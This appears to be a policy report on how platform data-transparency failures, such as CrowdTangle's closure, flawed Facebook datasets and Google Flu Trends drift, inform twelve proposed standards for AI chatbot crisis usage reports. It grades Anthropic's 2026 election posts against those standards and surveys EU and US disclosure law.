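### Tools that companies took away

CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* reports that Meta gave CrowdTangle to election boards in all US states in 2020 to help them quickly spot misinformation and attempts to keep people from voting. In 2024 Meta added a live dashboard for each EU country before the European elections. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, used CrowdTangle to look for accounts coordinating to share the same links, and his system sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. CrowdTangle couldn't show how many people had seen a post, and it covered only public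 pages, public groups and prominent accounts. Even so, it was fast and free, and tens of thousands of people could use it without knowing how to program.

More than 170 people and organisations, including Silverman, asked Meta to keep CrowdTangle running until January 2025. Meta refused, but promised on CrowdTangle's help page that the data would keep updating in real time until the last day.

The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better in some ways. It shows how many people viewed a post, and it includes comments and short videos. But commercial newsrooms can't apply for it, and researchers who want to run automated searches need approval from an ethics board. Some applicants waited a month or longer, which is too long for tracking a rumour that starts the day before a vote. CJR found that the library also didn't allow automatic exports, so Giglietto couldn't have run his system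 on it.

Small groups outside the United States and Europe seem to have lost the most. *The World's Growing Information Black Box* (Faust and Arnaudo, 2025) describes an Iraqi organisation where ten employees had used CrowdTangle but only one got access to the Content Library. The example comes from an unpublished survey of 28 groups that monitor online abuse and false information around the world. Three-quarters of them said research on the platforms had become harder.

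More than 85% of the same groups named X, formerly Twitter, among the platforms whose changes had hurt their work. In 2023 X ended free access to its programming interface, which researchers had used for years to collect public posts automatically. Faust and Arnaudo report that one respondent, who had studied online manipulation of elections in Uganda for more than a decade, complained of spending grant money on data fees instead of research. *There is More Online Election Discourse than Ever, But Researchers See Less* (Lukito and Dowling, 2025) adds that Reddit stopped supporting Pushshift, an archive many researchers had relied on. Anyone who had built a warning system on free data from these companies had to rebuild it or give it up.

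### Data that left out half the country

In 2018 Facebook promised academics data on how people viewed and shared links. The promise followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. A new body, Social Science One, would help decide which researchers got access. The data was slow to arrive, and BuzzFeed News reports that in December 2019 the chairs of Social Science One's European advisory committee publicly complained of "eternal delays".

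The main dataset, released in 2020, covered more than 38 million links shared between January 2017 and July 2019 and gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked or shared each one. The newest data were at least five months old on release, too old to use during a crisis, but researchers hoped to learn how false news had spread in earlier crises.

In September 2021, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (The New York Times, 2021) revealed that a dataset Facebook had given researchers covered only about half of its US users. Facebook had accidentally left out everyone whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Giglietto found the error by comparing the dataset with a public report on popular posts that Facebook had released the month before. Academics had by then been using the data for two years, according to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation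 to researchers* (Smith, 2021). Some said they had lost months of work, and one apparently suspected sabotage.

Facebook probably didn't sabotage the data, because the error made the company look worse. In an addendum to their earlier paper, Allen and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data for December 2018 and found that the share of US clicks that went to fake news sites fell from 10% to 7%. The missing users were less interested in fake news than those Facebook included. If the company had published the number of US accounts in the dataset, someone would probably have noticed on the first day that half were missing.

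#### How a privacy threshold inflated the share of fake news

The same dataset had a second problem. Facebook included only links that about 100 or more users had shared publicly, to protect people who shared private photo albums or payment links. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the dataset with a panel of Americans whose web browsing the company Nielsen records. Fake news sites received 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the panel, but 10% in Facebook's original dataset.

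Fake news publishers want strangers to pass their stories on, so their links easily reach 100 public shares. An advert for shoes may get many clicks but few shares. The researchers checked how many of 1,000 links from the panel were in Facebook's dataset. The table uses their results to show how the 100-share threshold distorts the proportions.

| Type of site | Share of clicks in the panel | Share of links that passed the threshold | Clicks left out of every 100 | Share of what is left |
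|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 2.1 | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 12 | 39% |
| Everything else | 74% | 23% | 17 | 55% |

The threshold removed more than two-thirds of the clicks and nearly tripled the apparent share of fake news. Facebook's accidental omission of half the users explains most of the remaining gap between 7% and 10%. The panel's 2.5% is uncertain because it represents only about 25 of the 1,000 links, and Nielsen tracked only desktop computers. But the corrected dataset also gives 7%, which strongly supports the explanation.

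The random noise that Facebook also added to the counts didn't bias the totals. Allen and colleagues suggest relying on noise alone, or publishing at least the name of the website when a link falls below the threshold.

### Political ads that went missing

Facebook opened its Ad Library, a public archive of political advertising, in May 2018. It shows each ad, who paid for it, and roughly how much they spent and how many people saw it. In March 2019, two months before the European Parliament elections, Facebook added an interface for automated searches.

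Mozilla's *Data Collection Log* (2019) describes its researchers' attempts to download the ads every day. Facebook allowed 4,800 requests a day, or about 171 for each of the 28 member states. At that rate, searching once for each of Germany's 1,380 candidates would have taken eight days. Searches for a word missed a third of the ads that contained it. On 4 May, a single search covering the whole EU returned 6,449 ads, while separate searches for each country returned 130,936.

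The interface often sent the same ads over and over until the researchers gave up. They reported the faults, but on 5 May Facebook blocked their report and told them they were reporting too many faults. Facebook fixed the repetition on 16 May, around the time *The New York Times* wrote about the problems. The interface broke again two days later and stayed broken through the last day of voting.

Google published its political ads as a file that anyone could download, and Mozilla had no technical trouble with it, though that doesn't prove the file was complete. A crisis report should use the same format because a table with one row for each topic and hour is much harder to break than a search engine, and anyone who saves a copy can check later whether the company has changed it.

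On 10 December 2019, two days before Britain's general election, about 74,000 political ads disappeared from Facebook's archive, 40% of those it held for the country. *Facebook promised transparency on political ads*, a CNN report published by KVIA, says that the nonprofit Who Targets Me noticed because ads it had already used in its research no longer came up in searches. The archive showed that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had spent less than £200, when the true figure was around £100,000, and a voter who looked him up during the fault would have had no reason to doubt the lower figure. Facebook restored the British ads before polling day but couldn't say how many had gone missing.

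#### Mislabelled ads

Facebook permanently archives an ad only if the advertiser declares it as political or Facebook decides that it is. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues checked how well Facebook found undeclared political ads. From July 2020 to February 2021, they saved the 33.8 million ads they could find from 215,030 advertisers. They had to collect them while the ads were running, because an undeclared ad that Facebook doesn't recognise as political disappears from the public website when it stops running.

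An audit by Cybersecurity for Democracy, a New York University group, found that Facebook caught about 32,000 undeclared political ads, missed about 117,000, and wrongly flagged about 40,000 other ads. The group's *Summary of findings* puts the error rate at 83%.

The archive as a whole was much more complete than that number suggests, because most political advertisers declared their ads. The missed ads equal only about 3% of the 4.2 million political ads in the study. The 83% also excludes ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, which outsiders never see. But the study covered only advertisers who already had at least one ad in the archive, so any who never declared an ad and never got caught would be missing from both the archive and the audit.

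The errors also varied greatly by country. Facebook missed under 1% of ads from clearly political advertisers in the United States, but 45% in Malaysia. A chatbot developer that tests its classifier on American conversations and then publishes figures for a war in Sudan could easily have the same problem. More than five years after the archive opened, *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) still listed faulty detection among its main limitations.

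### How Google Flu Trends drifted

Google Flu Trends is the closest precedent for measuring a crisis through private questions, because it used people's search queries. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected the same figure from doctors, but its reports took one to two weeks, while Google's estimates took about a day.

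To build its flu model, Google compared 50 million common searches with several years of CDC data and kept the 45 that matched best. This method was likely to pick up searches that rise every winter for other reasons. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season.

Then in spring 2009 a new flu virus arrived outside the usual season, and the model missed it. Google rebuilt the model that September, using data from the pandemic's first 20 weeks. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared both versions with the doctors' reports. The last column of the table compares the total illness each source showed above the normal level for the time of year.

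| Outbreak | Peak, from doctors | Peak, from Google | Extra illness in Google's estimate, as a share of the doctors' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009, rebuilt model | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13, rebuilt model | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends overestimated the flu peak by about 74%, and its estimate of extra illness over the whole season was almost three times the figure from doctors' reports. It placed the start of the outbreak eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. Its weekly estimates still tracked the doctors' reports fairly well (an R² of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit), so anyone who checked only the correlation would have thought the system was working.

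News coverage of a severe flu season probably made healthy people search for symptoms. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of such a steady error. In 2011 it began suggesting further searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have led to extra flu searches. Outsiders couldn't test this properly because Google had never published the 45 searches it used to make the estimates.

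Google also replaced its old estimates when it rebuilt the model. The new chart made it look as if the system had detected the spring 2009 outbreak, which the original model had missed. This is a good reason for a crisis report to keep showing its first figures beside the revised ones.

Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media: A new tool for outbreak surveillance*. Its data had value, though. Combining Google's estimates with the CDC's slightly older reports gave less than half the average error of Google's estimates alone, and about a quarter less error than a projection from the CDC reports alone. If Google had kept correcting its model against the doctors' figures, its system might have stayed useful for much longer.

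### Publishing the flattering numbers

In July 2020 the journalist Kevin Roose began using data from CrowdTangle to post a daily list of the ten links with the most engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook. Right-wing commentators dominated the list. A Facebook executive replied that engagement was the wrong measure and that mainstream news reached far more people, but admitted that he couldn't share the data behind this claim.

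A year later, in August 2021, Facebook published some of this data in its first *Widely Viewed Content Report*, which covered April to June and listed the 20 most viewed websites, links, pages and posts in the United States. Zuckerman (2021), in *What content is popular on Facebook?*, points out that 13 of the 20 websites were so general, like YouTube and Amazon, that readers learned almost nothing from seeing them listed. Most of the content was harmless, and some was baffling. The top link, with 87.2 million views, went to a company that hires out former Green Bay Packers football players for golf and fishing trips. Spam was the most likely explanation for its ranking.

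Two days after the release, *The New York Times* revealed in *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts* that Facebook had prepared and shelved a similar report for January to March. The article describes internal emails in which executives debated whether the report would make the company look bad. The most viewed link in the shelved report, seen by nearly 54 million accounts, was a news story about a Florida doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The story was accurate and said that nobody had established a connection to the vaccine, but accounts that campaigned against vaccines had helped to spread it.

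Facebook released the shelved report the next day. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had wanted to fix problems in its system first, and conceded in Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021) that it was "guilty of cleaning up our house a bit". The withheld figure would have been useful to health officials in the spring of 2021, when they were trying to persuade people to get vaccinated and could have answered questions about that one story.

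The choice of measure also shaped the results. Facebook ranked websites by reach, the number of accounts that saw a link at least once. The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) tested the next quarterly report using a paid panel of users who shared their news feeds. When the reporters counted reach, their results were similar to Facebook's. When they counted every appearance of a link, The Daily Wire, a conservative site, rose 135 places to ninth, and The Western Journal rose 196 places to 13th. One woman in New Mexico had seen articles from the right-wing site Newsmax 1,065 times in three months, but she would count only once toward the site's reach.

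Facebook's numbers and its critics' numbers were probably both correct. Facebook could have published both reach, which shows how many people came across a story, and the number of appearances, which readers need if they worry about people seeing the same partisan site all day.

Meta later improved its *Widely Viewed Content Report* by adding an explanation of its methods, an archive of old editions and a log of corrections. It published figures for the first quarter of 2026, although Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had announced a move from quarterly to half-yearly releases. The 20 websites the report lists account for about 0.3% of what Americans see in their feeds, according to the report, so its readers still know very little about the other 99.7%.

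### Were the companies' reasons good ones?

Meta gave three main reasons for closing CrowdTangle: privacy and new legal requirements, the cost of running it, and the weakness of its measurements.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal showed that privacy is a serious reason to restrict some data. The Social Science One dataset needed precautions because a single link could expose someone's photo album. But privacy is a poor reason for closing CrowdTangle, which showed posts that were already public. The Content Library holds more sensitive material, such as comments from ordinary users, so stricter access to that part makes sense. Meta could have required an application to see the comments and left posts by politicians and large pages open to everyone.

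Meta said it had designed the Content Library to meet European data access rules, but in April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against the company and said CrowdTangle had no adequate replacement.

The cost of keeping the old tool running is hard to judge from outside. Meta's help page says that closing it would let the company concentrate resources on the new one, but gives no figure. Maintaining two systems for years would be wasteful, but the signatories had asked for less than five extra months, and Meta was already committed to running the tool until mid-August. For a company of Meta's size, the saving can hardly have justified losing the tool during a presidential campaign. Faust and Arnaudo argue that platforms came to see data access as a burden with little benefit, since the findings might embarrass them.

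Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" because it couldn't measure reach. Meta was right about this limitation, since a post with many angry comments may have had few viewers. Meta addressed it by adding view counts in the Content Library, but it didn't need to shut out commercial newsrooms to do that. Meta had also considered CrowdTangle good enough for state election boards in 2020 and for the whole EU in the spring of 2024.

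Embarrassment explains the company's behaviour better than any of its stated reasons, though no document proves that it was the deciding motive. Executives had spent a year explaining away Roose's daily list, and CJR reports that nobody could have produced that list with the Content Library as it stood in 2024. A chatbot developer whose figures lead to unwelcome headlines will face the same temptation, with a much better privacy argument to use as cover.

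### Which lessons apply to private conversations

Outsiders discovered most of these failures by comparing a company's data with another source. They can't make some of those comparisons for chatbots, because users don't post their conversations in public.

| Failure | How outsiders found it | Could they do the same for a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| British ads vanished | Their own saved copies of the ads | Only for published tables, which they can save |
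| Data left out half of US users | A second release from the same company | Yes, if the developer publishes overlapping figures |
| Facebook missed political ads | Every ad running on a public website | No |
| Flu estimates were too high | Doctors' reports | Partly, with helpline calls and provisional ballots |
| Rankings showed only reach | A panel of paid volunteers | Yes for a country, rarely for a county |
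| Facebook shelved a report | Leaked emails | Only through another leak, or an auditor who can see what staff counted |

The third row is the biggest loss. When Facebook's official interface was inadequate, Le Pochat and colleagues collected the ads from the public website. Researchers can do something similar with Grok's public replies on X, but they can't collect private chats this way. Nor should they, since a CrowdTangle for chatbots, with a link to each conversation, would expose what users said in private. Outsiders will therefore depend on the developer for evidence that social media researchers could gather without permission, which makes the planted conversations and repeat counts described earlier much more important.

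The second row is more encouraging. Giglietto found Facebook's error because the company had released two sets of numbers that should have agreed, and an AI developer can easily make the same kind of comparison possible. For example, one team could publish daily election counts while another publishes a monthly report on all topics, using its own sample. If the daily counts implied 300,000 election conversations in October and the monthly report implied 150,000, someone would ask about the difference.

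The problem with thresholds applies almost unchanged to chatbots. Suppose 1,000 people in a county ask about voting. Of these, 300 ask about the Lincoln High rumour, and the other 700 ask about a hundred different problems, seven people for each. If a topic needs at least 25 people to be listed, only the rumour appears in the report, and officials may conclude that nobody is worried about anything else. The solution is to publish both the total of 1,000 and the number of people whose topics were too small to list, which is 700. Neither number reveals anything about an individual.

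Developers should also expect their measures to drift as Google's did. A new feature, such as the voting information that Anthropic planned for Claude, can prompt more questions even if voters are no more confused. The developer can measure this effect by showing the feature to a random half of users for a few days and comparing the two halves. It should run the test in September, when voters lose little by not having the feature. After that, it should include a dated list of product changes in the report, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a new feature for that of a rumour.

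Facebook ranked websites by reach, which counts each person once. Counting chatbot users the same way protects privacy and suits an election office, but it would hide someone who spends six hours a day discussing a stolen election with a chatbot. An occasional national figure for how many conversations the heaviest users have on a topic would fill this gap, and the extra noise would do little harm at national scale.

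If an AI developer stopped publishing its usage counts, outside monitors would lose more than they did when CrowdTangle closed. Researchers could still open Facebook then and read what a candidate had posted. Without the developer's counts, they would have only panels, surveys and their own tests of the chatbot, none of which can show what one county's voters are asking on a given afternoon. An election office should therefore keep logging its helpline calls even when the developer's figures are good. The CDC kept collecting doctors' reports while Google Flu Trends was running, so it still had a working system when Google's stopped.

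## Minimum quality standards for crisis reporting

In late March 2019, just before Facebook opened its political ad archive to automated searches, Mozilla and a group of researchers published five guidelines for such archives. Mozilla Foundation's *An inside look at our campaign to hold Google and Facebook accountable* says they timed this to give the European Commission a benchmark for judging the companies. Google's archive later met four of the guidelines and Facebook's met two, according to Mozilla's *Google’s Ad API is Better Than Facebook’s, But…* (2019).

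Crisis reporting needs a similar benchmark, written before the first figures come out. The company then knows what it has to do and can't complain later that its critics designed the test to make it fail.

### What existing standards cover

Mozilla's *Facebook and Google* (2019) sets guidelines for ad archives that are specific enough to check. An ad should appear in the archive within 24 hours, and researchers should be able to download a day's data in under two hours. The archive should go back ten years, the company should fix faults promptly, and anyone should be able to use and share the data. The weakness is that none of these five guidelines requires an outside check of the archive's contents. *Platform ad archives* (2019) notes that researchers had criticised the archives as incomplete or unreliable.

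Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) adds such a check. A working group that included CrowdTangle co-founder Brandon Silverman wrote this framework for access to public posts on large platforms. It recommends free, searchable, real-time access. Researchers should be able to download and share the data in a non-proprietary format, with reasonable limits on automated requests and enough notice of changes. They should also be able to audit the data, partly by collecting posts themselves, and the largest platforms should use outside auditors. Audits matter even more for chatbots because outsiders can't collect private conversations.

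The same framework has a useful rule about who must report. A platform owes researchers a data service once it has 10 million monthly users worldwide, and a separate one for any country where its monthly users exceed 10% of the population. If the rule applied to chatbots, Pew's June survey suggests that ChatGPT and Gemini would owe a report on the United States. Claude would probably fall below the country threshold, since 6% of American adults said they used it, but that is about 16 million people, which would probably meet the worldwide threshold. The country threshold matters most in small countries, whose crises a developer in California might otherwise ignore.

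The closest thing to a standard for AI usage data is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Among other things, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers whether developers disclose which distribution channels give them usage data, how usage splits between consumers and businesses, and how it varies by geography. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes the gap between American and foreign developers' scores partly to what they disclose about usage. These disclosures are useful for understanding a developer's normal business, but a company could get full marks for all three without publishing anything in the last week of an election campaign.

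*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that disclosures should contain enough information for people to act on, that somebody must verify them, and that companies should report in a standard form. It also warns against rules that burden small companies without changing what large ones do.

### Twelve standards

Rules marked "new" in the table have no published source and are inferences from the failures of earlier tools. The pass marks are also new, except for the 24-hour limit, which comes from Mozilla.

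| Standard | Rule | Failure it prevents | Test and pass mark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Mark every channel as counted, not counted or not visible | Readers mistake a blank for a zero | Look up the consumer app, business accounts, the API, cloud resellers and government networks. All five have an entry. | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* for channels; the three labels are new |
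| Denominator | Print the total beside every share | Growth in overall use hides or imitates growth in one topic | Convert every share into a number using only the report. All convert. | New |
| Definitions | Publish the exact labelling question before the crisis | The company picks the most flattering definition afterwards | Two outsiders label 100 public conversations, half of them on the topic. They agree on at least 90. | *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* for standard reporting; the rest is new |
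| Error rates | Publish the share of that day's checked flags that were correct | False flags pass for real cases | Look for the rate beside each count. It is at least 80% from 200 checks, or staff have read every flag. | New |
| Latency | Publish at a fixed hour | Figures arrive after the decision | Compare the publication time with the end of the data. The gap is under 24 hours. | Mozilla; Knight-Georgetown Institute |
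| Breakdowns | Use the smallest areas that are useful to officials and safe for users | A national average hides a local problem | For each topic, list the states without a figure. Together they hold under 5% of voters. | Knight-Georgetown Institute for country and language; the rest is new |
| Stable method | Run old and new methods side by side before any change | A new model looks like a new trend | Read the dated list of changes. Each has at least a day of overlap. | Mozilla and Knight-Georgetown Institute for stability; overlap is new |
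| Revisions and redactions | Keep first figures visible and log everything changed or withheld | Embarrassing results vanish | Save each file and compare it with the online version a week later. The log explains every difference. | Anthropic for redactions; the rest is new |
| Equal access | Give everyone the same file at the same minute, free | Rich or friendly groups learn more | A newsroom and a small foreign charity try to download it. Both succeed without applying. | Mozilla; Knight-Georgetown Institute |
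| Privacy method | State the minimum threshold in people and the total ε per person for the whole crisis | A small ε per report hides a large total | Add up the losses over the schedule, and have outsiders attack a practice release. The sum matches and they identify nobody. | Anthropic for the attack; the rest is new |
| Outside verification | Let an auditor plant conversations or repeat a count | Half the users are missing and nobody notices | Compare the published count with the planted one. The difference is within the expected error. | Knight-Georgetown Institute for audits; the method is new |
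| Notice before closure | Give six months' notice, and never close in the three months before a national election | Monitors lose their tool in mid-campaign | Look for a public, dated promise. It exists before the crisis. | Knight-Georgetown Institute for notice; the periods are new |

Companies may object to the denominator rule because rivals would learn their total traffic. They can instead publish the sample size and a traffic index that sets, say, the previous Monday at 100. Without the index, shares can mislead. The election share of US conversations on Claude.ai rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day, but if total traffic also doubled, the number of election conversations rose about twentyfold.

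The test for definitions uses a sample in which half the conversations are on the topic, because people can agree about a rare topic without understanding its definition. If only one conversation in 200 concerns voting, two people who always answer "no" will agree perfectly. In the balanced sample, 90% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, which is better than the 0.70 in the work behind Microsoft's topic labels.

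Checking 200 flags to estimate error rates is a compromise between precision and staff time. If 160 are correct, the true share of correct flags is probably between 74% and 86%, which is precise enough to distinguish a rumour that has doubled in a week from one that has held steady. Rare categories will usually fall below the 80% standard, so staff have to read every flag in them or print "too rare to measure".

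A log of redactions should report each redaction as a share of the category it affects. Anthropic altered or withheld a small share of all conversations in its pilot, but even a small share can include most of the misuse. There should also be a log of revisions. *Silent Revision* (2026) set out to measure undisclosed changes in the safety frameworks of leading AI developers, and anyone can look for undisclosed changes in usage figures by saving each day's file.

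Equal access requires a downloadable data file as well as a web page. Free Systems could estimate the effect of the spring primaries only because Anthropic publishes its Economic Index as a dataset with a row for each state and month. The four percentages in Anthropic's October post would not allow such an estimate.

The twelve standards aren't equally important, so a score such as "nine out of twelve" could hide a serious fault. Nobody should draw conclusions from a report that fails on denominators, definitions or error rates, however quickly it comes out. A report that fails only on latency is no help during the crisis but may still be useful to a historian or an official planning the next election.

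### A specimen daily report

The company and every figure in this specimen are invented.

Example AI: US election report for Monday 6 November 2028 (INVENTED FIGURES)

| Topic | People asking for the first time since 9 October (likely range) | Previous Monday | Checked flags that were correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to vote | 90,000 (87,000–93,000) | 41,000 | 94% | 2% |
| Late or missing mail ballot | 25,500 (24,000–27,000) | 19,000 | 85% | 4% |
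| Voter identification | 21,600 (20,600–22,600) | 12,000 | 90% | 3% |
| Polling place moved or closed | 4,000 (3,700–4,300) | 900 | 80% | 12% |
| Requests that broke election rules | Fewer than 25 | Fewer than 25 | Staff read every flag | Not applicable |

| Note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published | 9 a.m. Eastern, Tuesday 7 November, nine hours after the data ended |
| Counted | All US conversations in the consumer app, in English and Spanish |
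| Not counted | Business accounts, API |
| Not visible | Cloud resellers, government networks |
| Active users | 8.0 million (previous Monday: 7.1 million) |
| State figures | In a separate file. 13 of 204 withheld for having fewer than 25 people, all for "moved or closed", in states with about 4% of voters |
| Method | Unchanged since 9 October. Exact questions in a separate file |
| Product changes | 2 November: all users began seeing a polling-place lookup card |
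| Revisions | None |
| Other redactions | None |
| Privacy | Each person counts once per topic in 30 days. Total ε of 2 per person, covering the counts but not the staff checks |
| Outside check | On 1 November an auditor had 60 accounts ask about each of two invented polling places. Counts: 56 and 53 (expected: 49–59) |
| Private warnings | Four sent to county offices. List to follow after the polls close |
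| Closure | This report will continue until at least 31 January 2029 |

The fourth topic should worry election officials most. The number of people asking about moved or closed polling places more than quadrupled in a week, while active users rose by only 13%. About 480 people got a wrong answer. The public table omits the names of the places, but the county offices already have them.

The first topic needs more caution. Questions about where to vote more than doubled, but the new lookup card may have prompted many of them.

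### Grading Anthropic's 2026 releases

Anthropic published three posts about the midterms. In the April post, Anthropic reported its tests of whether Claude searched the web when it needed current election information. That post contains no usage figures, so the table grades only the other two. Anthropic never presented those two as daily crisis reports, so their low marks for speed do not mean that it broke a promise.

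| Standard | 14 October | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Partly: names the product and country, but the share of Claude use elsewhere is unclear | Partly: same |
| Denominator | Pass: 250,000 US conversations in one week | Partly: shares of one day's US conversations, with an unclear sample size |
| Definitions | Partly: describes the political category with examples, but the exact question is unclear | Partly: "broadly defined" |
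| Error rates | Partly: a confidence interval for voting advice, but unclear labelling errors | Unclear, though small errors matter less for shares this large |
| Latency | Fail: 17 days | Fail: 30 days |
| Breakdowns | Partly: four national categories | Partly: separates judicial races and ballot measures from other contests |
| Stable method | Not applicable to a single week | Unclear whether the political category matches October's |
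| Revisions and redactions | Unclear | Unclear |
| Equal access | Pass: a free public page | Pass: same |
| Privacy method | Pass: a tool with published methods, and national shares that identify nobody | Pass on risk: same kind of national shares |
| Outside verification | None known | None known |
| Notice before closure | No known promise of regular figures | No known promise of regular figures |

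The October post is statistically stronger. In it, Anthropic also said it expected the political and election shares to rise as the vote approached. Both did, and a published forecast is more convincing than an explanation given afterwards. The confidence interval EconoTimes reported covers only sampling error, not labelling mistakes.

The December post has more of what an official would want to know, but its opening claim, that more people used Claude during the midterms than during any previous US election, is weak. Anthropic says 2024 was the first major election year in which Claude was available, so the comparison is with one presidential election, early in the product's life. The number of active users during each election would have been far more informative.

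A possible change of definition is more serious. The October figure of 5.75% covers "politics, public policy, or social issues", while the December figure of about 10% covers "politics, broadly defined". These may well be the same category, in which case the political share nearly doubled. If the second is narrower, the true rise was larger. Anthropic could settle this in one sentence by saying whether the definition changed.

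Anthropic could fix most of this with little effort. It already samples conversations daily and would only need to keep its labelling questions from October the same. An outside check would take more work, but the company already involved auditors and outside researchers in its pilot. Anthropic's marks are low mainly because it published enough detail to reveal shortcomings, whereas OpenAI's election page had no usage figures to grade.

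### When the standards conflict

No report can meet all twelve standards perfectly, and the right compromise depends on the crisis.

| Conflict | Election | War | Security incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or accuracy | Warn officials before checking; check before publishing | Same for aid agencies, but publish less | Send warning signs fast; take time over who did it |
| Detail or privacy | Merge small counties until they meet the threshold | Detail yields | Detail yields in public; defenders get it privately |
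| Stable method or correction | Publish both series until the vote | Correct at once | Correct at once |
| Open method or security | Publish the questions | Keep some topics secret | Keep detection methods secret |

#### Speed against accuracy

The cost of a false alarm determines how sure the developer should be. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct warning, *C* the harm from a false one, and *p* the chance that the rumour is real and spreading. A warning is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently:

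p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a correct warning saves 300 voters a wasted trip of 20 minutes each, or 6,000 minutes in total. A mistaken call from the developer to the election office wastes ten minutes, so the call is worth making if there is at least a one-in-600 chance that the rumour is real. A mistaken public announcement might send 1,000 people to the wrong place and waste 20,000 minutes, so the developer should be at least 77% sure before making one. These numbers are invented, but realistic ones would probably also show that the developer needs to be much surer before warning the public than before calling the office.

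In a security incident, the same reasoning favours sharing the warning signs immediately but waiting to name a culprit. A false alarm about an attack method wastes an afternoon for a bank's security team, but blaming the wrong government could do enormous damage.

#### Detail against privacy

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's framework for public posts is a poor guide to this conflict. It proposes relative thresholds for small countries, since 10,000 views mean much more in Malta than in India. That makes sense for identifying influential posts, but a privacy threshold can't shrink with the population, because ten people who ask about a sensitive subject are, if anything, easier to recognise in Malta.

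Reports will therefore always give less detail about small places. In an election, the developer can merge neighbouring counties until the group reaches 25 people, and the county offices can work out together where the problem is. In a war, even a merged area may be too small to be safe, so the developer has to publish less detail. After a cyberattack, the same problem arises with industries. If a country has only three chemical manufacturers, a table that lists one of them as a victim nearly identifies the company.

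#### Stability against correction

Suppose staff discover on the Saturday before an election that the classifier has been counting jokes about voting as questions. If they fix it immediately, Sunday's figures will drop and readers may think interest has collapsed, but leaving it would mean knowingly publishing wrong numbers. The developer should therefore publish the old and corrected series side by side until the polls close, if the privacy budget allows both. During a war, the developer should instead correct the figures at once and note the break, because a war has no set end date and people's questions change so fast that a long unbroken series is less useful.

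#### Openness against security

Outsiders can use published definitions to check the figures, but an attacker can also use them to choose which questions to plant. In an election, the benefit outweighs this risk because the obvious topics are already known and the developer can still hide its alert thresholds. In a war, publishing even the list of topics can do harm. If the list includes a particular river crossing, soldiers will guess that people are using it. The developer should show such entries only to an auditor, and publish the number of secret topics so that readers know the list is incomplete.

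## Who can require publication and who starts it in a crisis

A developer could meet all twelve standards in one election and stop publishing the report before the next. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States seems to require an AI company to tell the public what people are asking its chatbot during a crisis. European law comes closer, because it lets regulators and approved researchers demand some of a company's data.

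| Law | What the company provides | Who receives it | Timing | Could it include counts of what people ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 24 | Average monthly users | The public | Every six months | No |
| Same, Article 36 | An assessment of its part in a crisis, and reports on its response | European Commission | Dates that the Commission sets | Possibly |
| Same, Article 40(4) | Internal data for research on systemic risks | Vetted researchers | Months after they apply | Yes |
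| Same, Article 40(12) | Data already public on its service | Researchers | Real time where possible | Not for private chats |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | Reports of serious incidents | Regulators | Usually within 15 days | No |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports | The public and the state | 15 days for incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports | The public and the state | 72 hours for incidents | No |
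| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits | The public and the state | Audits from 2028 | Apparently not |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Early access to new models (voluntary) | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | No |

### ChatGPT's designation in Europe

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission designates them. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections and public security. Stan (2026),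 in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

ChatGPT is the first AI assistant on the Commission's list. It was still the only one on 18 October, when Peers (2026) last updated a summary of the law in *Digital Services Act*. The law firm Burges Salmon expects the makers of other assistants that search the web to be studying the decision closely.

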